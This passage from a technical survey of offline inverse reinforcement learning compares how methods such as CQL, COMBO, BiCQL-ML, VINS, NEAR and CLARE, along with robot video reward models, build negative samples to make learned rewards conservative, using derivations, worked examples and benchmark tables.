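This avoids the division by zero for any pair that the rollouts reach. If the same policy supplies $\rho$ and the rollouts in the mixture, a pair that occurs only in rollouts has $d=0$ and receives a penalty of $\beta/(1-f)$. With an equal mixture, the penalty is $2\beta$, however rare the pair is. A pair that occurs only in the log receives a bonus of $\beta/f$. COMBO can therefore overestimate the values of logged states that the current policy seldom visits. Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound only for the average value over starting states, given a large enough $\beta$.

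COMBO's wider range of negatives helped most when the task differed from the logged behaviour. In one test, Yu and colleagues took data from a simulated two-legged runner learning to run and relabelled the rewards to favour jumping. COMBO's average return was 5,309, compared with 741 for CQL and 1,809 for the best logged episode. In another test, a robot arm had to learn to close a door using data from opening one. COMBO succeeded in 98.3% of trials and CQL in 36.7%. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, COMBO scored highest among the offline reinforcement learning methods in 9 of 12 settings.

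The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, and on which states were penalised. On medium-quality data from Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the normalised score was 81.9 with $\beta=5$ and 1.9 with $\beta=0.5$. But on mixed data from the two-legged runner, the stronger penalty cut the score from 55.1 to 9.3. Penalising only states from rollouts gave 97.2 on medium Hopper data, compared with 56.0 for a mixture of rollout and logged states. On Walker2d, however, rollout states alone gave 1.8 and the mixture gave 81.9.

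Yu and colleagues choose among such settings without running the policy, by picking the one with the lowest average Q on pushed-down pairs relative to logged pairs. This rule cannot be applied directly to reward learning, because multiplying a learned reward by ten makes a negative difference between these averages ten times as negative without changing the best policy.

### The reward version beside them

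The closest reward loss is the one that Al-Hafez and colleagues use, with its squared penalty averaged over equal shares of expert data and negatives. If $d_f$ now stands for that mixture, its solution can be written as

$$r^*(s,a)=0-\frac{1}{2c}\cdot\frac{\nu(s,a)-\rho^E(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}.$$

This has the same form as COMBO's solution, with $1/(2c)$ in place of $\beta$ and zero in place of the Bellman target $y$.

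| | CQL | COMBO | Reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned function | Q-value | Q-value | Reward |
| Pushes down on | Sampled actions at logged states | Model rollouts | Any chosen negatives |
| Pushes up on | All logged pairs | All logged pairs | Expert pairs |
| Squared term pulls towards | Observed reward plus next value | The same, partly from the model | Zero |
| Lower bound on | Policy's value at each logged state | Policy's average value at the start | Nothing until scale and offset are fixed |

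Conservative reward learning has the same freedom to choose the sampling distribution as conservative Q-learning. Yue and colleagues call *CLARE* similar to COMBO "in spirit", because both lower their learned estimates on rollouts.

A CQL penalty of 4 means four units of the logged reward, and someone can check the resulting estimate by running the policy and adding up the rewards it earns. Demonstrations contain no rewards to set these units, so "a lower bound on the true reward" has no meaning until someone fixes the scale and offset. In the corridor, suppose the expert's true reward is 1 for each step in cell 6 and 0 elsewhere. A reward of 0 in cell 6 and −1 elsewhere ranks all policies identically as long as the task never ends. A learned reward of −0.5 for cell 0 is conservative relative to the first version but too optimistic relative to the second.

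A convention can fix the reward's offset and scale, for instance by setting the expert's average reward to 0 and the reward's range to 1. The safety argument from Zhao and colleagues, which requires the learned reward never to exceed the true one, can apply only once both are fixed. Even then, reward can be shifted between earlier and later states without changing the best policy, so the demonstrations do not fully determine the reward.

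Guarantees about the policy are easier to give. Yue and colleagues assume that the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and bound how much less true reward the learned policy collects than the expert. Their bound depends on the model's errors and on how far the policy's visits differ from the expert's. It does not include the learned reward, so the learned reward's offset cannot affect the bound.

### Where a low score takes effect

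A reward influences behaviour through planning. If the learned reward for cell 0 falls from 2 to 0, the value of walking left from cell 3 falls from 14.58 to zero, and the value of walking left from cells 1 and 2 also falls. A single well-placed negative sample can therefore lower the value of a whole route, provided the planner correctly predicts where the route leads.

A mistake spreads in the same way. If a false negative gives cell 4 a reward of −1, the value of walking right falls by 0.9 at cell 3, 0.81 at cell 2 and 0.66 at cell 0.

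By contrast, lowering one entry of a finished Q-table affects only the action chosen in that entry's state. In the corridor, CQL would lower the Q-value of "left" at cell 3, where the expert always went right. It would not help an agent that starts in cell 1, because that cell is not in the log.

During training the difference is smaller. CQL and COMBO subtract their penalties inside the Bellman update, so a low value at one state-action pair lowers the targets of the pairs that lead to it, to the extent that the policy takes the penalised action. In the tabular case, COMBO's update is the same as ordinary value learning with $\beta(\rho-d)/d_f$ subtracted from the reward. The learned functions still differ, because a Q-function has one environment's transitions built into it, whereas a planner can combine a reward with new transitions. This makes a reward more useful, but it also means the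 reward will be applied to states that its training never covered.

### BiCQL-ML

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) uses CQL to infer a reward. It alternates between training a reward network and a Q network on offline data, without a separate policy network or a dynamics model.

In the first step, Park holds the current reward $r$ fixed and trains $Q$ with the CQL loss, with $r$ replacing CQL's observed reward. The loss uses the soft Bellman target $r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')$, where $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ includes the entropy bonus of maximum-entropy IRL.

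The second step updates the reward. Park's aim is to make the expert's actions likely under the softmax policy of Q. With Q held fixed, however, that likelihood does not depend on the reward, so its gradient is zero. Park therefore uses a regression instead:

$$\min_r\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(s,a)-(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'))\big)^2\Big].$$

Park calls the target a soft advantage. It is also the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward. The paper's formula averages over all the offline data, but its algorithm samples only expert transitions.

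Substituting the first step's solution for a table into the second shows what one full round does to a logged pair:

$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\alpha\left(1-\frac{\pi_Q(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_Q$ is the softmax policy of Q and $\pi_D$ gives the frequencies of the logged actions. The reward for an action rises where the softmax policy takes it less often than it appears in the log, and falls where the policy takes it more often. With $\alpha=0$ the reward would stay at its random initial value. All the information about the expert's preferences comes from CQL's penalty, which works here because it is an imitation loss.

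The penalty encourages imitation of whatever actions are in the log, though. If a weaker policy visited the same states as the expert, Q learns from the mixture of their actions, even when the reward regression uses only expert transitions.

Park proves that the alternation converges to a unique reward, assuming that one full round is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two rewards closer together. More precisely, the sensitivity of Q to the reward, multiplied by the sensitivity of the reward to Q, must be less than 1.

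This assumption fails for any reward network that can add a constant to its output. Adding $c$ to the reward raises every Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$. The shift doesn't affect CQL's penalty, because the penalty compares actions within a state. The regression target therefore rises by $c$, so two rewards that differ by a constant stay equally far apart, and the product of the sensitivities is at least 1. The two steps also preserve shifts of reward between earlier and later states. Training may still converge, but which of the many equivalent rewards it converges to depends partly on the starting weights. The theorem also differs from the algorithm in its second step, which maximises the likelihood instead of performing the regression.

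### Results, and reusing the reward

Park tested the method on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) that are also standard in D4RL, using 1 or 10 expert trajectories and 42 random seeds. To evaluate a reward, Park froze it and trained a new policy on it with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Park compared the method with behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly, and with two imitation methods, DAC and ValueDICE.

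With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on three of the four robots, and ValueDICE was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah. With ten, BiCQL-ML matched or beat the other methods on all four, and it and ValueDICE both came close to the best possible return on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Park gives the returns only as learning curves, so these leads are hard to quantify. The comparison does not include *CLARE* or any other method that makes the reward itself conservative.

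BiCQL-ML never trains its reward network on negative samples. The conservative penalty lowers Q-values, and the reward regression uses only logged transitions. At a logged state, the average change in reward per round, weighted by how often each action occurs in the log, is $\alpha$ times the probability that the softmax policy gives to unlogged actions. This average is at least zero, so training tends to raise the rewards of logged state-action pairs, and no term lowers the rewards of other pairs. If the targets at expert pairs are similar, a network that outputs the same high reward everywhere fits them well.

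The reward can also fail to capture the expert's preference when a state has only one logged action. Q can then satisfy the penalty with very low values for all the other actions. The softmax policy almost always picks the logged action, so the update above shrinks to zero and the expert's preference is represented in Q but not in the reward.

The experiments are some evidence against the worst case. Soft Actor-Critic could search for unlogged behaviour with high rewards, and it still learned to do well. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, episodes end when the robot falls, so a reward that is merely positive could explain part of this success. HalfCheetah's episodes do not end early, so the agent would learn nothing from a constant reward. The good returns there suggest that the reward network learned something more specific about running.

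But these tests used the same robots as the demonstrations. With a heavier robot or a different floor, a policy would reach other states, where the reward depends entirely on how the network extrapolates. Q is the safer of the two outputs for choosing actions at logged states in the original environment, because its training included unlogged actions. Extending the regression to those actions would make the reward conservative too, but the target requires the next state, which the log does not contain for unlogged actions. Predicting it would require a dynamics model, one of the components that Park set out to avoid.

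## Negatives made by perturbing demonstrated states

A simple way to make a negative is to take a state from the demonstrations and move it slightly. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019) used this idea in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling* to build an imitation method called Value Iteration with Negative Sampling (VINS). VINS learns a value function for a known reward, which is −1 for every step until the robot reaches its goal. Because the reward is given, VINS is not an IRL method, but its sampling method can also be used to train a reward network.

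VINS learns only from successful trajectories. An efficient expert visits a small part of the state space. A policy that copies the expert's actions makes small errors that carry it outside this part, and there it makes larger errors. Luo, Xu and Ma wanted a value function that would lead the policy back. They reasoned that if a state near the expert's path were better than the path itself, the expert would probably have gone there.

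### The target and the loss

Let $U$ be the set of states the expert can visit, $\Pi_U(s)$ the member of $U$ nearest to $s$, and $V^E$ the expert's value function. Outside $U$, the target is

$$V(s)=V^{E}(\Pi_U(s))-\lambda\,\lVert s-\Pi_U(s)\rVert.$$

An unvisited state gets the value of the nearest demonstrated state, minus $\lambda$ times the distance to it. Training can't enforce this everywhere, so VINS draws a demonstrated state $s$, adds Gaussian noise to get $\tilde s$, and minimises

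$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\bar V(s)-\lambda\lVert s-\tilde s\rVert-V(\tilde s)\big)^2\right],$$

where $\bar V$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. A second loss fits the demonstrated states themselves by ordinary value learning.

Suppose $s$ is five steps from the goal, so its value is −5. The noise moves the robot's arm by 0.3 units, and $\lambda=10$. The target for $\tilde s$ is then $-5-10\times0.3=-8$. A state that the noise has barely moved gets almost no deduction. Training lowers a prediction of −2 toward the target and raises a prediction of −12. The common loss for rewards keeps lowering a negative's reward until a penalty stops it, whereas this loss sets a target value for each negative.

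$\lambda$ determines how much progress the policy will give up to return to the path. Suppose that from $\tilde s$, one action advances a step but stays 0.3 units off the path, and another returns to the path without advancing. The first leads to a value of $-4-0.3\lambda$ and the second to $-5$, so the policy returns whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.3. The target is meant to steer the policy, and it is often wrong as an estimate of true value because a state beside the path may be just as close to the goal.

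The loss uses $s$ in place of the nearest demonstrated state. Luo, Xu and Ma justify this by assuming that the demonstrations lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, where a random direction is likely to be almost perpendicular to the surface. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the expected share of its squared length that runs along a $k$-dimensional surface in $d$ dimensions is $k/d$. This share is 5% for a path through 20 dimensions but a third for a path through three.

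In the experiments, the variance of the noise in each coordinate was proportional to that coordinate's variance in the demonstrations. If an expert moves along a straight line parallel to one axis, nearly all of this noise runs along the path, so many negatives land on or near states the expert visits. These are false negatives, and the value-learning loss has to counteract their effect.

### When the policy corrects itself

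VINS also trains a dynamics model $M$ on the demonstrations. At each step, the policy takes the action whose predicted next state $M(s,a)$ has the highest value, choosing only from actions within a distance $\zeta$ of the behavioural cloning action.

Luo, Xu and Ma prove that this policy, starting from a demonstrated state, stays within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrated states. If the expert makes steady progress, the policy also ends up near the goal. The result requires locally correctable dynamics, meaning that from any state slightly off the path, some action close to the expert's reduces the distance from the path to at most a fraction $q<1$ of what it was. A robot that has fallen off a cliff violates this condition. The dynamics model must be accurate near the demonstrations and the cloned actions, and the cloned policy must be accurate on the demonstrated states, but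 both may be wrong elsewhere. The functions involved must be smooth, and $\lambda$ must be at least $\kappa/((1-q)\varepsilon)$. The term $\kappa$ covers errors in the model and the value function, plus the largest difference in path value between the actions under consideration.

The proof compares the chosen action with the correcting one. The correcting action leads to a state at most $q\varepsilon$ from the path, with a deduction of at most $\lambda q\varepsilon$. The policy can prefer a state at distance $d$ only if errors and differences in path value, which total at most $\kappa$, make up for its larger deduction. Therefore $d\le q\varepsilon+\kappa/\lambda$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $q=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$, setting $\lambda=20$ keeps $d$ within 0.1, while $\lambda=10$ guarantees only 0.15.

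The theorem assumes a value function that already meets the target up to a small error, but it does not show that training on random negatives produces such a function.

### Results on a simulated arm

Luo, Xu and Ma tested VINS on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and carry it to a target (Pick) or push it there (Push). They ran each method with 10 random seeds and estimated success rates from 2,000 trials. A random policy succeeds about 5% of the time.

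| Success rate (%) | Pick, 100 demonstrations | Pick, 200 | Push, 100 | Push, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 66.8 | 82.0 | 37.3 | 51.3 |
| VINS | 75.7 | 84.0 | 44.0 | 55.2 |
| VINS without negatives | 48.5 | 71.6 | 29.3 | 38.7 |
| VINS, search not centred on cloned actions | 28.5 | 43.6 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| The same, with the true dynamics | 51.4 | 62.3 | 40.7 | 42.9 |

Without negatives, choosing actions by learned value did worse than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert. Adding negatives raised success on Pick with 100 demonstrations by 27 percentage points, but much of that gain came from correcting the value function's extrapolation errors. The value-based method with negatives beat behavioural cloning by 8.9 points at 100 demonstrations and by 2.0 points at 200.

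VINS also depended on staying close to the cloned actions. When the search was not centred on them, success on Pick with 100 demonstrations fell to 28.5%. Using the true dynamics instead of the learned model raised it to 51.4%, still below behavioural cloning. An inaccurate model therefore explains only part of the drop in success. The rest may come from wrong values farther from the demonstrations, or from a random search that tried too few good actions.

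### Unseen states and unseen actions

Luo, Xu and Ma argue for penalising unseen states but not unseen actions. If the demonstrations come from a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane and never steers sharply, they don't contain the sharp turn that a car may need after drifting towards the edge. A penalty on unseen actions would discourage this recovery along with the mistakes. Luo, Xu and Ma therefore do not expect a conservatively extrapolated Q-function to help.

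CQL succeeds even though it lowers the values of unlogged actions. It lowers them at logged states, where an unlogged action often leads away from the data and recovery is seldom necessary. The penalty does harm when the network generalises it to a drifted state where the same action would be right. Many of CQL's benchmark datasets also come from imperfect policies, so they may include recoveries that clean demonstrations lack. In the door-closing test, where the robot had to depart from the logged behaviour, CQL succeeded far less often than COMBO, which takes its negatives from model rollouts. This result is consistent with the penalty doing harm away from the data, but it isn't a clean test because COMBO penalises actions too.

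Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, provide evidence that the two aims are compatible. Their method, SCAS, trains a policy to return from unfamiliar states to high-value states in the data. They found, in theory and in experiments, that this also suppresses unfamiliar actions. SCAS performed well on standard benchmarks and was more robust to disturbances in the environment. Penalising states can thus deter many bad actions through their consequences while leaving recoveries available. However, it can't distinguish between two actions that lead to the same state when one is worse than the other, such as moving a joint gently or violently.

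Comparing only actions within a state has a different limitation because it doesn't rank the states themselves. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) analyses an energy function trained to match how the expert's action probabilities change as the action varies within a fixed state. For a maximum-entropy expert, this recovers the soft Q-function only up to a constant that can differ from state to state. In the corridor, such a function could compare stepping left with stepping right in cell 3, but it could not show whether cell 0 is better than cell 6. Negatives at unseen states are one way to compare those two cells.

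### Choosing the perturbation

VINS needed a different perturbation for each task. Luo, Xu and Ma moved only the arm for Push, and the arm or the gripper for Pick. They also tuned the overall noise level and hand-picked which state variables the value function received. These choices rely on a guess about which mistakes the policy will make. In Push, for example, no negative showed the block sliding off course with the arm still behind it.

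If the noise is too weak, the negatives stay closer to the path than the policy's real errors. If it is too strong, $s$ may no longer be the demonstrated state nearest to $\tilde s$, which would make the target wrong. Strong noise also spreads the samples thinly, and the number needed to fill a region grows quickly with its dimension.

Noise can also produce impossible states, such as an arm inside the table or a closed gripper "holding" a block ten centimetres away. The robot will never reach them, so wrong values there do no direct harm. But giving these states low values may also lower the values of possible states nearby.

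The problem is worse with images, because adding Gaussian noise to the pixels of a successful grasp still gives a picture of a successful grasp, only grainier, and a network can learn to give grainy images low scores. Luo, Xu and Ma acknowledge that their perturbation may not make sense for pixels and suggest adding noise to a learned representation instead.

The VINS policy compares only the values of the next states, so a narrow band of low values around the demonstrations can be enough to steer it back toward them. A similar band of low rewards may not be enough for a reward network, because a planner that adds up rewards along a whole route may cross the band if the predicted rewards on the other side are higher.

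In the corridor, negatives one cell away from the demonstrated states land in cell 2. Suppose training on them lowers that cell's reward to $-m$, while cell 0 keeps its mistaken reward of 2. From cell 3, walking left then earns $14.58-0.9m$ and walking right earns 7.29, so the agent goes left unless $m$ exceeds 8.1. If cell 1 also has a reward of $-m$, then $m$ only needs to exceed about 4.3. Perturbations used to train a reward must therefore extend as far as the policy might go, or the reward must keep falling with distance.

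### Energy rewards from noised demonstrations

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, learn a reward that does keep falling, at least as far as the noise reaches. Their data are recordings of human motion, without actions. Each example $x$ is a pair of successive states. Training adds Gaussian noise at several scales $\sigma$ and teaches the network which way leads back to the original. With the sign chosen so that high scores are good, the reward's gradient at a noised example $x'$ should match, on average,

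$$\frac{x-x'}{\sigma^2}.$$

This technique is called denoising score matching. The noised examples serve as negatives, but they have no reward labels and determine only the reward's slope. For a single demonstrated point $x$, the resulting reward at $x'$ is $-\lVert x'-x\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. With $\sigma=1$, it is 0.5 below the peak at distance 1, 2 below at distance 2 and 8 below at distance 4. This deduction grows with the square of the distance, rather than linearly as in VINS. Because the noise perturbs both states and their successors, the slopes relate the rewards of different states, leaving only one overall constant undetermined at each noise scale. In regions the noise does not reach, the network extrapolates as before.

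The largest noise scale has to cover whatever the worst policy might do, and the smallest has to preserve the detail of the expert's motion. Diwan and colleagues start policy training at the largest scale and move to smaller ones as the returns improve. They compute the reward at every scale by dividing the output of one network by $\sigma$. Dividing a reward by a positive number does not change the best policy, so switching scales can affect learning only through the size of the rewards and the squashing function then applied to them. This may be why switching made little difference to walking and running. On a harder task, holding a martial-arts crane pose, it reduced the average error in body position from 1.38 to 0.94.

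Reward training is offline because it uses only the recordings. The policy then trains in a simulator. Diwan and colleagues compared the method with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which trains a classifier on the policy's own behaviour as the policy learns. They ran each method five times per task.

| Average pose error (lower is better) | Clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
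| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

Noised demonstrations did about as well as samples from the policy when there were many recordings, but clearly worse when there was only one. Diwan and colleagues attribute the worse result to the difficulty of modelling the expert's whole distribution from so little data. They also found that the policy can settle into poor behaviour when the data contain a movement and its reverse equally often.

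### Synthetic failures for robot reward models

Designers of reward models for robots have found other ways to perturb demonstrations. These models take a video and an instruction, such as "open the drawer", and score how well the robot is carrying out the instruction. Most do not infer a reward by IRL, because their training data include explicit scores for progress. But their designers face the same shortage of failures, since the large public datasets consist mainly of successes.

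*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) creates examples of failure by playing parts of successful videos backwards. The usual training target for frame $t$ of a $T$-frame video is $t/T$. The algorithm cuts the video at a random frame and adds some of the preceding frames in reverse order, and their targets fall accordingly. If it cuts a 100-frame video at frame 60 and rewinds 20 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. In reverse, a robot grasping a cup appears to drop it. The algorithm also pairs videos with unrelated instructions and sets the target to zero for every frame.

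To test the reward, Zhang and colleagues collected failures, near-successes and successes from policies at different stages of training on 17 simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the correct order was 0.82. Without rewinding, it fell to 0.56. On the training demonstrations, the scores followed the passage of time perfectly with or without rewinding, so a test on those videos would not have shown the difference. They did not run a corresponding test without the mismatched instructions.

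An hour of practice with the learned reward raised a real two-armed robot's average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. The robot also received a bonus each time a human supervisor signalled success, so the improvement is not due to the learned reward alone. Rewinding can produce impossible sequences too. Zhang and colleagues consider them harmless because a real robot will never produce them, but this does not account for how the network generalises from them.

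In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) kept the successful video and changed the instruction. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a language model might propose "place pepper in the shelf", which deserves partial credit, or "clean the pot on the stove", which deserves none. They also cut videos short to create incomplete attempts. Another model checked each example against a scale from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. The training data also included real successes and failures from RoboArena, a collection of human-scored robot trials.

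| Training data | Average error, whole test set | Average error, RoboArena trials |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The table supports a narrower conclusion than Lee and colleagues' claim that real failures from one type of robot are not enough for a general reward model. The synthetic negatives greatly reduced errors on a test set made up largely of examples generated the same way and verified by people. They made almost no difference on natural failures, perhaps because the model had already trained on real failures from the same source. Rewinding helped in *ReWiND* when the training data contained no real failures.

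The full method, with a larger network, did produce a reward that worked on a real robot. Success rose from 5% to 50% on moving a toy and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer, compared with 75% and 90% under human rewards. Each figure comes from 20 trials. No policy was trained on a reward model without the synthetic negatives.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combined rewound videos, mismatched instructions and real failures as negatives. Its model learns partly from comparisons, so a failed attempt doesn't need a score if it can be paired with a better one. *CriticHack* optimised policies against this model, and the robot stacked the wrong cube more often, even though the model had been trained on all three kinds of negatives.

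Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, describe failures that such negatives miss. Rewound videos train a network to score backward motion lower, but a robot dropping an object doesn't look like a video played backward. A mismatched instruction usually changes the whole task, whereas a robot that puts the right object in the wrong place gets only one detail wrong. They tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, and none reliably detected lost progress. Robometer detected 26% of these losses. *RoboReward*'s smaller model detected 4%, partly because its five-point scale is too coarse to register most changes. Robometer detected more than half of the cases in which a robot undid something it had already achieved. This may be because rewound videos resemble such failures, but Robometer's training on real failures may also have contributed.

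Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that altered successes can't represent the failures that occur when a policy reacts to its own mistakes. They compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot trials. The models ranked 72–77% of pairs correctly on picking and placing objects, but only 52–62% on using tools, where guessing would give 50%. Only one of the three, a ReWiND model, relied on altered videos. The other two also did worse on tool use, so the comparison does not show that altered videos caused the drop. One of these other two models became about 8% more accurate on simple tasks when given videos of real failures with descriptions. On the hardest tasks it improved only when the examples also had frame-by-frame scores.

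A simulator can make perturbations more realistic. *DenseReward* (2026) uses one to generate 12,000 of the 27,000 episodes in its dataset, with a range of outcomes. *SOLE-R1* (2026) inserts random actions at any point in a demonstration and simulates what follows. Some of these episodes end in failure, while others return to a later state on the expert's path, and the progress score at each step comes from the simulator's geometry. The model therefore sees departures that recover, which VINS would have penalized based on distance alone. Real videos have no simulator state, so *SOLE-R1* falls back on reversing segments of the recording.

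## Negatives from rollouts in a learned dynamics model

Perturbing demonstrations requires guessing which mistakes the policy will make. With a dynamics model, the algorithm can instead run the policy in simulation and use the mistakes it makes there as negatives. In the corridor, simulated walks to cell 0 would lower the mistaken reward of 2 at that cell, as real walks do in online IRL. But this only works if the model correctly predicts where left steps lead, even though the expert never took one.

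*CLARE* (Yue et al., ICLR 2023) takes its negatives from rollouts in a learned dynamics model and uses the model's uncertainty to determine which logged behaviour to reward.

### The algorithm

1. Train seven neural networks on all the logged transitions, expert and diverse. Each predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state. Keep the five that predict held-out transitions best.
2. Give every logged state-action pair a weight $\beta(s,a)$, based on how uncertain the networks are about it. The weights then stay fixed.
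3. Improve the policy inside the model. Start from randomly chosen logged states and run the policy for five steps, picking one of the five networks at random at each step. Train the policy on these rollouts with Soft Actor-Critic and the current reward.
4. Update the reward. Push it down on the rollouts, including those stored from earlier rounds, and push it up on the weighted data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

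The policy update also includes a term that raises the probability of logged actions. Yue and colleagues found that it speeds up training, but they have no theoretical guarantee for it.

Training takes about 5 to 10 rounds. Each round updates the policy 10,000 times but the reward only 5 times, so the reward network receives 25 to 50 updates in total. The theorem about the learned policy describes the point where both have converged, which may not happen with so few reward updates.

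### What the reward loss aims for

Write $\hat\rho^{\pi}$ for the policy's occupancy measure in the model, $\tilde\rho^{E}$ for the frequencies in the expert data, and $\tilde\rho^{D}$ for those in the expert and diverse data pooled together. The loss is

$$L(r)=Z_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^{\pi}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho^{E}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho^{D}}[\beta\, r]+Z_\beta\,\psi(r),\qquad Z_\beta=1+\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho^{D}}[\beta].$$

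The first term lowers the reward on rollouts, and the second raises it on expert data. The third raises the reward on logged pairs with positive weights and lowers it on those with negative weights. The factor $Z_\beta$ makes the total downward push on the reward equal the total upward push.

Collecting the terms that involve logged data gives a single target distribution:

$$\rho^{*}(s,a)=\frac{\tilde\rho^{E}(s,a)+\beta(s,a)\,\tilde\rho^{D}(s,a)}{Z_\beta}.$$

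The loss is then $Z_\beta$ times the common loss for negative sampling, with $\rho^*$ in place of the expert's distribution. Yue and colleagues prove that, at convergence, the policy maximises

$$\alpha H(\hat\rho)-Z_\beta\,D_\psi(\hat\rho,\rho^{*})$$

over all the occupancy measures that are possible in the model. $D_\psi$ is a distance between distributions, and its form depends on the regulariser. Restricting the reward to a fixed range, for example, gives a multiple of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The policy therefore tries to match a weighted mix of expert and pooled data, while the entropy term encourages it to randomise.

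The proof swaps the order of the two optimisations. For a fixed policy, the loss-minimising reward best separates the policy's visits from the target, and its loss measures the distance between them. Optimising the policy then reduces that distance. The theorem requires $\beta\ge-\tilde\rho^E/\tilde\rho^D$ on every logged pair, so that no target frequency is negative.

All of this matching takes place inside the learned dynamics model, so a policy that reproduces the target perfectly there can still behave differently in the real environment.

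### The bound on lost return

A second theorem limits that difference. Let $T$ be the true transition probabilities and $\hat T$ the model's, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward under the policy's real occupancy measure. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(T,\hat T)\big]+2D_{TV}(\hat\rho^{\pi},\tilde\rho^{E})+2D_{TV}(\tilde\rho^{E},\rho^{E}).$$

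The three terms measure the model's error where the policy goes, the difference between the policy's simulated visits and the demonstrations, and the difference between the demonstrations and the expert's full behaviour. Training can reduce the first two, but only more demonstrations can reduce the third.

The derivation starts by bounding the difference between two policies' average rewards by twice the total variation distance between their real visit distributions. The triangle inequality then bounds that distance by the sum of three others: from the policy's real visits to its simulated visits, from the simulated visits to the demonstrations, and from the demonstrations to the expert's visits. A prediction error at one step can misplace every later state, and summing these effects over the discounted future gives the factor that multiplies the model error.

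With $\gamma=0.99$, the value used in the experiments, this factor is 198. Average rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 2, and the bound becomes uninformative once the model error is just over 1%. The theorem also assumes finite state and action spaces. In the simulated robot tasks, the next state is deterministic, so its total variation distance from any Gaussian prediction is 1, however accurate the prediction. The bound explains the algorithm's design but can't guarantee a policy's performance on these benchmarks.

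Yue and colleagues use it to choose the weights. Let $c(s,a)$ be 198 times the model's error at a pair, or the corresponding multiple for another discount factor. If the target starts out equal to the expert data, moving a small amount of probability from one pair to another adds twice that amount to the distance from the demonstrations and reduces the model-error term by that amount times the difference in $c$. The move therefore helps only if the first pair's $c$ exceeds the second's by more than 2. The best target removes the expert's probability from every pair whose $c$ is more than 2 above the minimum and gives it to the pairs with the lowest $c$.

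This calculation allows any distribution as a target, including ones that no policy can produce. In the corridor, suppose the model is inaccurate only in cell 4. The target would then give cell 4 no visits and cell 6 many, although an agent starting in cell 3 can't reach cell 6 without crossing cell 4. Every simulated crossing would push down the learned reward for cell 4, even though the expert's path has to go through it.

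### The weights in practice

The true model error is unknown, so *CLARE* substitutes the networks' own uncertainty. Each network predicts a covariance matrix for the next state, and the largest of the five, measured by its overall size, supplies $c(s,a)$. The user chooses a threshold $u$, and smaller thresholds are more conservative. Let $D_E$ be the number of expert points and $D$ the number of all points. Let $N'$ count the points of either kind at or below the threshold, and $N''$ the expert points above it. Then

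$$\beta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{N''D}{N'D_E} & \text{for points at or below } u,\\[2mm] -\dfrac{D}{D_E} & \text{for expert points above } u,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{for diverse points above } u.\end{cases}$$

A dataset might contain 5,000 expert points and 5,000 medium points from a partly trained policy. If 8,000 of these 10,000 points fall below the threshold and 500 expert points lie above it, each trusted point has weight $500\times10{,}000/(8{,}000\times5{,}000)=0.125$, and each uncertain expert point has weight $-10{,}000/5{,}000=-2$.

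Each expert point has a frequency of 1/5,000, or 0.0002, in the expert data, and every point has a frequency of 0.0001 in the pooled data. For an uncertain expert point, the loss adds $-2\times0.0001$ to $0.0002$, giving zero. The 500 uncertain expert points accounted for 10% of the expert data's probability. The 8,000 trusted points receive $0.125\times0.0001$ each, which also totals 10%. $Z_\beta$ therefore equals 1, as it always does with these weights.

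| Points | Number | Weight | Target frequency per point | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted expert | 4,500 | 0.125 | 0.0002125 | 95.6% |
| Trusted medium | 3,500 | 0.125 | 0.0000125 | 4.4% |
| Uncertain expert | 500 | −2 | 0 | 0% |
| Uncertain medium | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A stricter threshold can change the mix considerably. If 3,000 expert points were uncertain, and 2,000 expert and 4,000 medium points were trusted, the trusted weight would be 1 and medium data would make up 40% of the target. *CLARE* guards against model error, so it can lead the policy to imitate mediocre behaviour that the model predicts well.

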